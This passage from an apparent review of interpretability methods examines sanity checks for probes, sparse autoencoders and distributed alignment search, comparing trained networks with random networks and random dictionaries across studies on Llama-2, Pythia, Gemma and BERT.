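where the fraction is the share of the variation in T that remains for someone who knows O. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is negative if the probe does worse than the simple-input baseline, 0 if it matches that baseline, and 1 if it recovers everything the input makes possible.

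Two probes on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, had very different raw scores but recovered a similar share of the headroom between floor and ceiling. Their target was a measure of how precisely a gene's activity could be estimated, and a baseline using only each cell's sequencing depth set the floor. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and the ceiling was 0.97 in both, so the normalised scores were 0.57 and 0.52.

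The result depends on the choice of O. A richer set of simple inputs raises the baseline, and no rule determines which inputs count as simple. Garg recommends choosing O before looking at the probe scores and reporting results for several choices when none is obviously right. For a probe that predicted the energy of a molecule's outermost electrons, adding shape and electrical properties to a list of the molecule's atoms lowered U only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69.

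### Coordinates from place names

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could predict a place's coordinates from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, as the models read the place's name. Some names already contain a good deal of information about location, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", which includes the name of a state. To measure this, Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained ordinary regression models on the counts, using the same training and test places as the original study.

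For places around the world, these models reached an R² of 0.61. The probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had reached 0.88. Garg could not estimate the ceiling, because predicting a city's location from its name requires geographical knowledge that the training examples do not supply, and set it to 1. This gives

U = (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.69,

or 0.70 without the rounding. The table includes the same comparison for other places and for dates.

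| Target | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B and 70B models | U, 7B and 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.54 |

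The claim about world geography holds up well, since spelling leaves much of the score unexplained. The claim about New York does not hold up well, because the larger model's score lies within the 95% confidence interval for the floor (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's lies below it. The improvement with size could come from better use of borough names and street numbers as easily as from a map of the city, which Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models may form.

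The activations can add information even when a probe scores below the floor, because the probe may pick up some clues that the spelling model misses while missing others. Conditional probing tests for this by giving a probe both O and the activations, then measuring how much better it does than a probe given only O.

The values of U are approximate. They are too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if a better text model could predict more from the spelling. Beating the spelling floor also doesn't show that Llama-2 computes locations in its later layers. Token embeddings alone predicted locations fairly well in the Pythia experiment, so part of Llama-2's advantage may come from its token embeddings.

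Garg also applied the method to probes for Othello boards and for true and false statements. Only some of the scores were far above the floor.

### User attributes

The most complete failure in the reanalysis concerns what a chatbot represents about its user. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that linear probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They took this as evidence that the model represents the user internally. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations in the study while playing users with a given attribute.

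Garg trained a classifier on n-grams, which here means single words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters. It identified age with 98% accuracy (compared with 98% for the published probes), gender with 92% (94%), education with 97% (96%) and socioeconomic status with 96% (97%). The published probes' scores were all within the confidence intervals of the n-gram results. Chen and colleagues' second set of probes, which they used to steer the model's answers, scored between 91% and 96%, lower than the n-gram classifier on every attribute.

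The n-gram classifier did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. This means some of its clues are patterns specific to the model that wrote the text, which a probe could also learn.

U is of little use here because the floor is already close to a perfect score. For gender, a floor of 0.92 and a probe score of 0.94 give a U of about 0.27. The floor's confidence interval extends to 0.94, and at that value U would be zero. The raw scores are enough to show that the probes provide no evidence of a user model. They don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks one, since the conversations were written to reveal each attribute. A fair test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attributes.

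### Two ways to lose headroom

Suppose that the target depends on the simple inputs O and on a hidden variable Z, which the network has to infer from further evidence X. Garg proves that headroom can vanish for two reasons. If the target hardly depends on Z, knowing Z barely improves the prediction, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If X reveals little about Z, even a perfect reader of the input cannot do much better than O, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. This is weak identification. The corresponding limits are

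headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z|O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² MI(X;Z|O) / (2 Var(T)).

L(O) is the most the target can change per unit of Z, M is the most it can change over all values of Z, and MI is the information that X adds about Z.

To test this, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies that measure the same effect. Each study has an estimate and a sampling variance σ², which measures how noisy the estimate is. The true effects also vary across studies, with a hidden variance τ² between 0 and 0.5. The best weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), and the probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O is the set of sampling variances, Z is τ², and X is the set of estimates.

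For a precise study with σ² = 0.1, the weight is 10 if τ² = 0 and 1.7 if τ² = 0.5, so the target depends strongly on the hidden variance. For a noisy study with σ² = 5, the weight changes only from 0.20 to 0.18. Noise also makes it harder to tell from the estimates how much the true effects differ. Noisier studies reduce headroom for both reasons.

When Garg moved the largest transformer from its usual data to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but U hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09, so most of the lost headroom came from weak identification. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have made this look like a loss of information inside the network, because the improvement over O fell by about half.

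The network's error did rise on the noisier studies, from 3% above that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to about twice that estimator's error. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the network has to infer τ² from weaker evidence. The rest could come from how the network uses its estimate of τ², which a probe score cannot measure.

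## Sparse autoencoders with random networks and random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a network's activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each dictionary entry, or latent, responds to. It can therefore find features that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labels for a property the researcher chose in advance. Because a sparse autoencoder uses no labels, a researcher who wants a control can't shuffle them and has to randomise either the network or the autoencoder instead.

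### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. This arrangement, known as superposition, can work if only a few features are active at once.

An autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

A decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

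x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss as

loss = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁].

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises that sum.

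Suppose a two-dimensional activation can hold one of three features at a time, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A dictionary of these three directions reconstructs the second feature perfectly using one latent with an activation of 1. A dictionary of the two axes and their opposites also reconstructs it perfectly, but needs two latents with a total activation of 1.37. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the true directions.

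Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch so some tokens can have more active latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 if x̂ always equals x and 0 if x̂ is no better than the average activation.

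Nothing in the loss concerns meaning, or how the network uses a direction. Researchers have to test for those separately.

### How auto-interpretability scoring works

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers show a language model the passages on which a latent is most active and ask for a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5.

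*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a variant called fuzzing. It marks some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether those tokens activate the latent.

Both versions measure how well a description predicts a latent's activity. A latent that is active only on the word "tasks" can get an almost perfect score. Any network, even an untrained one, could produce such a latent if it gives "tasks" its own vector.

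### Autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of four versions of each model:

- the trained model,
- the untrained model, with the weights it had at step 0,
- a re-randomised model, with random weights of the same mean and variance throughout,
- a re-randomised model that kept its trained embedding and unembedding tables.

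They also ran the trained model but replaced the embedding with new random noise each time a token occurred. In this noise control, "cat" never has the same vector twice, so a latent cannot track the word.

The team trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and 64 latents per residual stream dimension, and scored 100 latents from each. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and all three random versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The trained and random versions were also much more similar to each other in explained variance than any of them was to the noise control.

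On several measures, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, especially in the total activation of the latents. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the size of the trained weights.

The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific and therefore easier to describe. The smallest model's dictionary had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the largest model's had 262,144. However, scores stayed similar when the team gave the 1-billion-parameter model only two latents per dimension and set k to 4, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

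That small dictionary also reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard one. The auto-interpretability score detected neither a poor autoencoder nor an untrained network.

### Token entropy and abstractness

The latents themselves look different. Two of them respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. In a re-randomised model, one latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", though the language model described it as responding to people or entities with authority. In the step-0 model, a latent was active on "trainers" whether the word meant coaches, training devices or shoes.

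Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. They took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated the share p(t) of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t).

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. A trained network combines information from several tokens over successive layers, so latents in later layers can respond to a topic or a type of phrase. A random network mostly passes on the identity of the current token, mixed with an average of its context.

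Entropy alone does not measure abstractness. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents followed noise and so responded to many tokens. Comparing each latent's entropy with its auto-interpretability score is more informative. In the random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower auto-interpretability scores. The trained model also had latents that were high on both, meaning they responded to many different tokens that a single description still covered.

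Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary. It would also miss some learned features. For example, a latent that responds to "bank" only when the text is about money depends on context, but it has zero entropy because it responds to a single token.

### Why a random network gives sparse latents

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. The network's input may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve that superposition. Alternatively, random layers may increase superposition or even create it.

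Preservation is easy to show for a linear layer. Let z be a long list of features, most of them near zero, and let the input be x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions and ε is a little noise. A layer with random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The output is a sum of the same sparse features along new directions, so we can use an autoencoder to look for them there, as in the input.

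To test whether random layers do more than this, the team generated data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed the data through an untrained two-layer MLP and trained autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread.

The autoencoders needed much less latent activity to reconstruct the superposed data than the noise at the inputs, but the difference was much smaller at the outputs. A random MLP therefore seems to produce activations that are fairly easy to describe sparsely, whatever its input. GloVe word vectors, which are learned from how often words occur together, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

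Heap and colleagues do not determine which explanation matters more in a transformer. But sparsity created from noise could not by itself explain the high auto-interpretability scores, because a latent must also respond to something in the text that a language model can describe. The noise control shows that this depends on each token having a consistent vector.

### Tests on which random networks do worse

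Other studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers, as Heap and colleagues note. This is consistent with the larger gap in small Pythia models, but neither result explains why the gap is larger in small models.

The largest difference comes from chess. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers that read the moves of chess games. The moves determine which piece is on each square, so the researchers knew what a good dictionary should contain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores. Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board, and board reconstruction measures how well the most precise latents recover the position in new games.

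| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best autoencoder on the trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A latent that tracks the current token cannot do well here, because the board position depends on all the moves so far. Heap and colleagues add that meaningful features in language tend to be rare, such as the word "serendipitous", whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare. Methods based on sparsity would then recover meaningful features more easily from text than from chess, even without training.

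Simple cues can raise even the chess scores. At layer 1, where probes recovered little information about the board, board reconstruction reached 0.52 because many pieces are on their starting squares. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded those pieces, the score fell to 0.01. A probe on a random transformer also scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, which is related to the move number and the way the moves are written.

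*The Signs Were Always There* searches individual dimensions for concepts without using an autoencoder. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, it takes a set of example tokens and tests whether the sign of any dimension separates them from the rest of the vocabulary. A concept counts as found if the best dimension scores at least 0.75. The method found nearly all the concepts in the trained models, none in untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in an untrained Mistral 7B.

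The method also searches for concepts without any examples. From 200 starting tokens, it found one group in total across the three untrained models, and that group included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

There was only one untrained copy of each model, but the gap is large. This gap doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, because this test is much stricter. Related words have unrelated vectors in an untrained embedding table, so no direction is likely to group animals together, although a latent can still respond to a single word. The test also allows only the network's own axes, while an autoencoder can choose any direction.

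A further comparison shows a smaller difference. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated the hidden units of a transformer's MLP as if they were latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the trained units had an auto-interpretability score of 0.710 and randomly initialised units scored 0.679. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.751 and 0.656. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.782, but comparing that with the random units' score would change both the network and the tool. The paper's error ranges are about 0.25 either way, so the gaps are weak evidence of a difference.

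These studies suggest that random networks do well when a latent only needs a simple description, but badly when it has to group different words or track a state that depends on the whole sequence.

### Dictionaries tested on known features

Randomising the autoencoder addresses a different problem. Even if the network has learned meaningful features, a high score doesn't show that the dictionary has found them, and nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check the dictionary against.

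Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, aiming for 20 active latents at a time. They counted one of the original directions as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

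When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them. The other designs had found different directions that gave a reasonable reconstruction.

In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the dictionary.

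Unlike real features, these features were independent of one another. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best. But this advantage did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random TopK dictionaries stayed competitive with the fully trained one.

### Frozen dictionaries on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues tested three partly random autoencoders on real activations. The frozen decoder has fixed random directions, and the encoder learns when to use them. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights that largely determine when each latent is active, while the autoencoder learns the thresholds and directions. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

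The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training, and most of its directions were still close to their initial values.

The main experiments used layer 12 of the trained Gemma-2-2B. The table shows results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds. The probing test trains a classifier on the one or five latents that best indicate a property, such as the sentiment or language of a text. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The aim is for the model to output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language its people speak. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the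 others alone.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the fourth measure, auto-interpretability, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, and that the usual metrics are not enough to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

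The results support the second conclusion better than the first. No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure, though the frozen decoder comes close on probing with one latent and the soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing. Across all models and layers, the trained dictionary was statistically significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing.

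An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails to change the chosen fact but leaves all the others alone. Some of the close results on editing also come from comparing decoders that both scored near this level. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing tasks, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The frozen decoder's 0.55 on Gemma is similarly not far above 0.5, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 does show successful editing.

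### How random the frozen dictionaries are

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature. This rules out a close match but leaves room for a useful partial one. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95 lowers the greatest possible alignment with a feature perpendicular to that direction to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for probing with one latent from 0.66 to 0.64.

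A latent's auto-interpretability score depends on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing or restricting the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a high score for the soft-frozen version doesn't show that random latents are interpretable. The frozen encoder is a better test. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, including one described as relating to kindness and positive traits.

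Some random latents are meaningful because Gemma, the trained network that produces the activations, already places related passages near one another. A random direction with a high threshold picks out the activations that lie furthest along it, and these will sometimes come from a cluster of related passages. With 73,728 latents to choose from, a probing test can also find one that happens to line up with the property being tested.

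*The Signs Were Always There* also compares a trained autoencoder with a dictionary made without training one. The dictionary consists of 16,000 groups of related tokens built from Gemma 3-4B's unembedding table. On four probing datasets, the autoencoder scored 0.891 with one latent and the dictionary scored 0.837, but the two were level with 50 latents. The groups contain learned information because the table is part of the trained model. The comparison therefore shows how much of the probing score is available without training an autoencoder, and doesn't cast doubt on whether the network learned something.

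Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and fully random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at the images that activated each latent. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### Edits limited to a few latents

Shi and colleagues report that frozen random dictionaries do worse than trained ones on a test from Makelov and colleagues of how well a dictionary can be used to control a model. The test uses GPT-2 and sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave the ticket to", which should continue with "Anna". A researcher can make the model behave as if the names were different by replacing an activation with one from a sentence with other names. The test checks whether changing at most a fixed number of latents has the same effect.

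The limit on the number of latents probably explains why. A random dictionary can represent the recipient's name by combining small contributions from many latents, so an edit can work only if it is allowed to change many of them. The editing test on Gemma trained a mask to choose which latents to transfer, so it depended less on the dictionary representing each fact with only a few latents.

Passing the stricter test still wouldn't show that a latent corresponds to a variable GPT-2 uses, because two dictionaries could give equally good control with different latents.

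### Different seeds, different latents

Researchers can also train the whole autoencoder and vary only its random starting weights. If the dictionary reflects a unique set of features in the network, different starting weights should produce much the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical activations in the same order. They matched the latents one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights were matched to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 latents.

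Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Older sparse autoencoders with the ‖z‖₁ penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

Shared latents had higher auto-interpretability scores on average, but many unshared latents were interpretable too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. An interpretable latent therefore won't necessarily appear in another run.

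The latents that Paulo and Belrose found with every seed were often among the most active, which fits the results on artificial data, where autoencoders recovered mainly the common features. Purely random dictionaries would share almost nothing at a threshold of 0.7, so an overlap of 30% to 42% shows that the activations determine part of the result. The shared part may not reflect learned computation, because latents that track single tokens might also recur across seeds in an untrained network, and Paulo and Belrose compared seeds only on trained networks.

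A shared seed can also create false agreement. Another group matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 and found that they corresponded well. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in the collection that group used had started from the same seed, and they think the match probably depends on this.

Sparse autoencoders can also disagree about individual latents while agreeing about the information they hold. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents change with the seed but the space they jointly span is stable. A researcher could then rely on the dictionary as a whole while being wary of claims about one latent.

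### A signal that does not need the trained dictionary

Chen and colleagues used a random dictionary to check a claim about the network rather than about its features. They asked whether fine-tuning changes Qwen3-1.7B in a reproducible way. They fine-tuned it for 29 steps on 900 examples of a model calling software functions.

They ran 500 texts through the model and measured how strongly each latent in layer 14 was active together with each latent in layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and compared the resulting graphs using

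distance = 1 − (links in both graphs) / (links in either graph).

The original and fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 apart. Part of that distance is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed also changed the graph. But fine-tuned models with different seeds were only 0.034 to 0.038 apart.

The team then replaced the trained autoencoder with random directions, keeping the same number of latents and the same sparsity, and could still detect the effect of fine-tuning. This strengthens the claim that the models differ, because the trained dictionary cannot have introduced the difference. The same result would weaken a claim that a trained dictionary had found the network's features, because a random dictionary would do as well. However, the team used only one random dictionary, and they compared the change with the variation between runs of a reinforcement-learning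 method instead of repeated runs of the fine-tuning.

Researchers cannot use the random dictionary to identify what changed. Using the trained dictionary, Chen and colleagues found that many of the lost links led to a single latent that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate. Their causal tests did not support the stronger claim that fine-tuning had rewired the model's computation.

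They also found that in the graph of a model trained with reinforcement learning, a few latents received a large share of the link weight. Reinforcement learning had not produced this concentration, because the original model had it too, with 1% of the active latents in layer 22 receiving 43% of the weight.

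## Intervention experiments on networks that cannot do the task

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations and observe the output. For example, if a direction in a language model represents whether a subject is singular or plural, moving an activation along that direction should change the next word from "is" to "are". Such a result is stronger evidence of use than a correlation is. But researchers usually search for a change that has the predicted effect, and a flexible enough search can find one even in a network with random weights.

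### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the source's activations into the base run, and lets that run finish. The researcher uses a proposed algorithm to predict the resulting output. For example, adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, but adding 18 and 11 does not. If part of the network's activations represents the carry, copying that part from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

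Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. In a slightly simplified version, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, V. It copies x₁ into V, then answers "true" if V and x₂ are both 1.

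Suppose that h₁ represents V. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap changes V to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, so the output should be "true". In the network, h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Only this one of the 16 pairs of base and source fails, so IIA is 94%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

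The swap failed because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives coordinates y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. If we swap y₁ instead of h₁ and then rotate the result forward again, all 16 swaps work. The backward rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts activations into coordinates and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables. To intervene on a variable V, the researcher applies φ to the source and base activation vectors, copies V's coordinates from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations.

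### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. The researcher freezes the network, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The search then makes many swaps, measures how far the outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference.

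Geiger and colleagues tested this on hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects and outputs whether the first pair and the last pair both match or both differ. In the first layer of a small trained network, the search reached an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object instead, IIA stayed near the chance level of 50%. The search can therefore reject even an algorithm that would solve the task.

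In a second experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. BERT perfectly matched an algorithm with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they then split the second variable's coordinates into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Despite the perfect IIA of the original match, BERT was apparently storing the words there rather than the relation between them.

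Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on random networks that performed hierarchical equality at chance. IIA stayed near 50% in small networks, but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They conclude that the method "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", but the rise in very wide networks suggests that it can partly do so, even when limited to rotations.

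### Why an unrestricted map always works

Nothing in the definition of an interchange intervention requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
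- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has activations that lead to it.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

No two inputs share an activation vector, so the vector determines the input and therefore V. An unrestricted map φ can then put the value of V in one coordinate and everything else about the input in the others. A swap that changes V produces a combination that no ordinary input produces. We can choose which activation vector φ⁻¹ assigns to that combination, so we choose one for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists, and the first keeps the number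 of combinations small enough for each to have its own vector.

If a swap leaves V unchanged, the network runs as usual, so it has to get the answer right without help from the swap. The theorem therefore assumes that the network solves the task.

The map in this proof is essentially a huge lookup table, and the network never has to compute V. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

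### Perfect scores on random language models

Random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Sutter and colleagues tested them using a small invertible neural network as the alignment map. On hierarchical equality, the best of five runs with the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a random network, where guessing would give 50%.

More complex maps also removed a difference in IIA between the trained network's layers. With rotations, IIA for the two equalities fell sharply by the third layer, which suggested that the equalities were easier to find early in the network. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity still scored about 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Further experiments suggest that the map used was too small to learn a perfect one.

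The language experiment used indirect object identification, in which a model must name the person who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about Anna and Tom. The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, as its one intermediate variable, and then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but IIA was 100% at every size when the weights were random.

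The map can steer a random model to the right name every time, even though the model cannot name the right person on its own. This is probably because the swapped coordinates can carry more information about the source than the value of V. The network then hardly ever runs on an ordinary activation vector.

Training gradually made the variable easier to find with a simple map, much as it makes some properties easier to extract with a probe. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy.

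The maps also failed on test texts with names that were not in the training texts. They had evidently learned to produce particular names rather than to change the variable in general. Testing on new names is a sensible precaution, but it separates learned computation from random structure only if a network that has learned the task can pass.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only rotations, they will miss any variable that a network represents non-linearly, but if they allow any transformation, they will find any algorithm they look for. There is no agreed limit between the two. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

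### Whether linear maps restore the test

One reply is that the theorem only rules out unrestricted maps, which few researchers use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks do, and researchers have disagreed about whether a network that plays Othello does too. If language models nearly always represent important variables linearly, researchers who use only linear maps will miss few of them.

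A small experiment supports this reply. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post by a single author, repeats the BERT experiment with rotations. Three runs on the trained model gave IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952. On a BERT with random weights, IIA was 0.360, 0.385 or 0.393, depending on how many coordinates each variable had.

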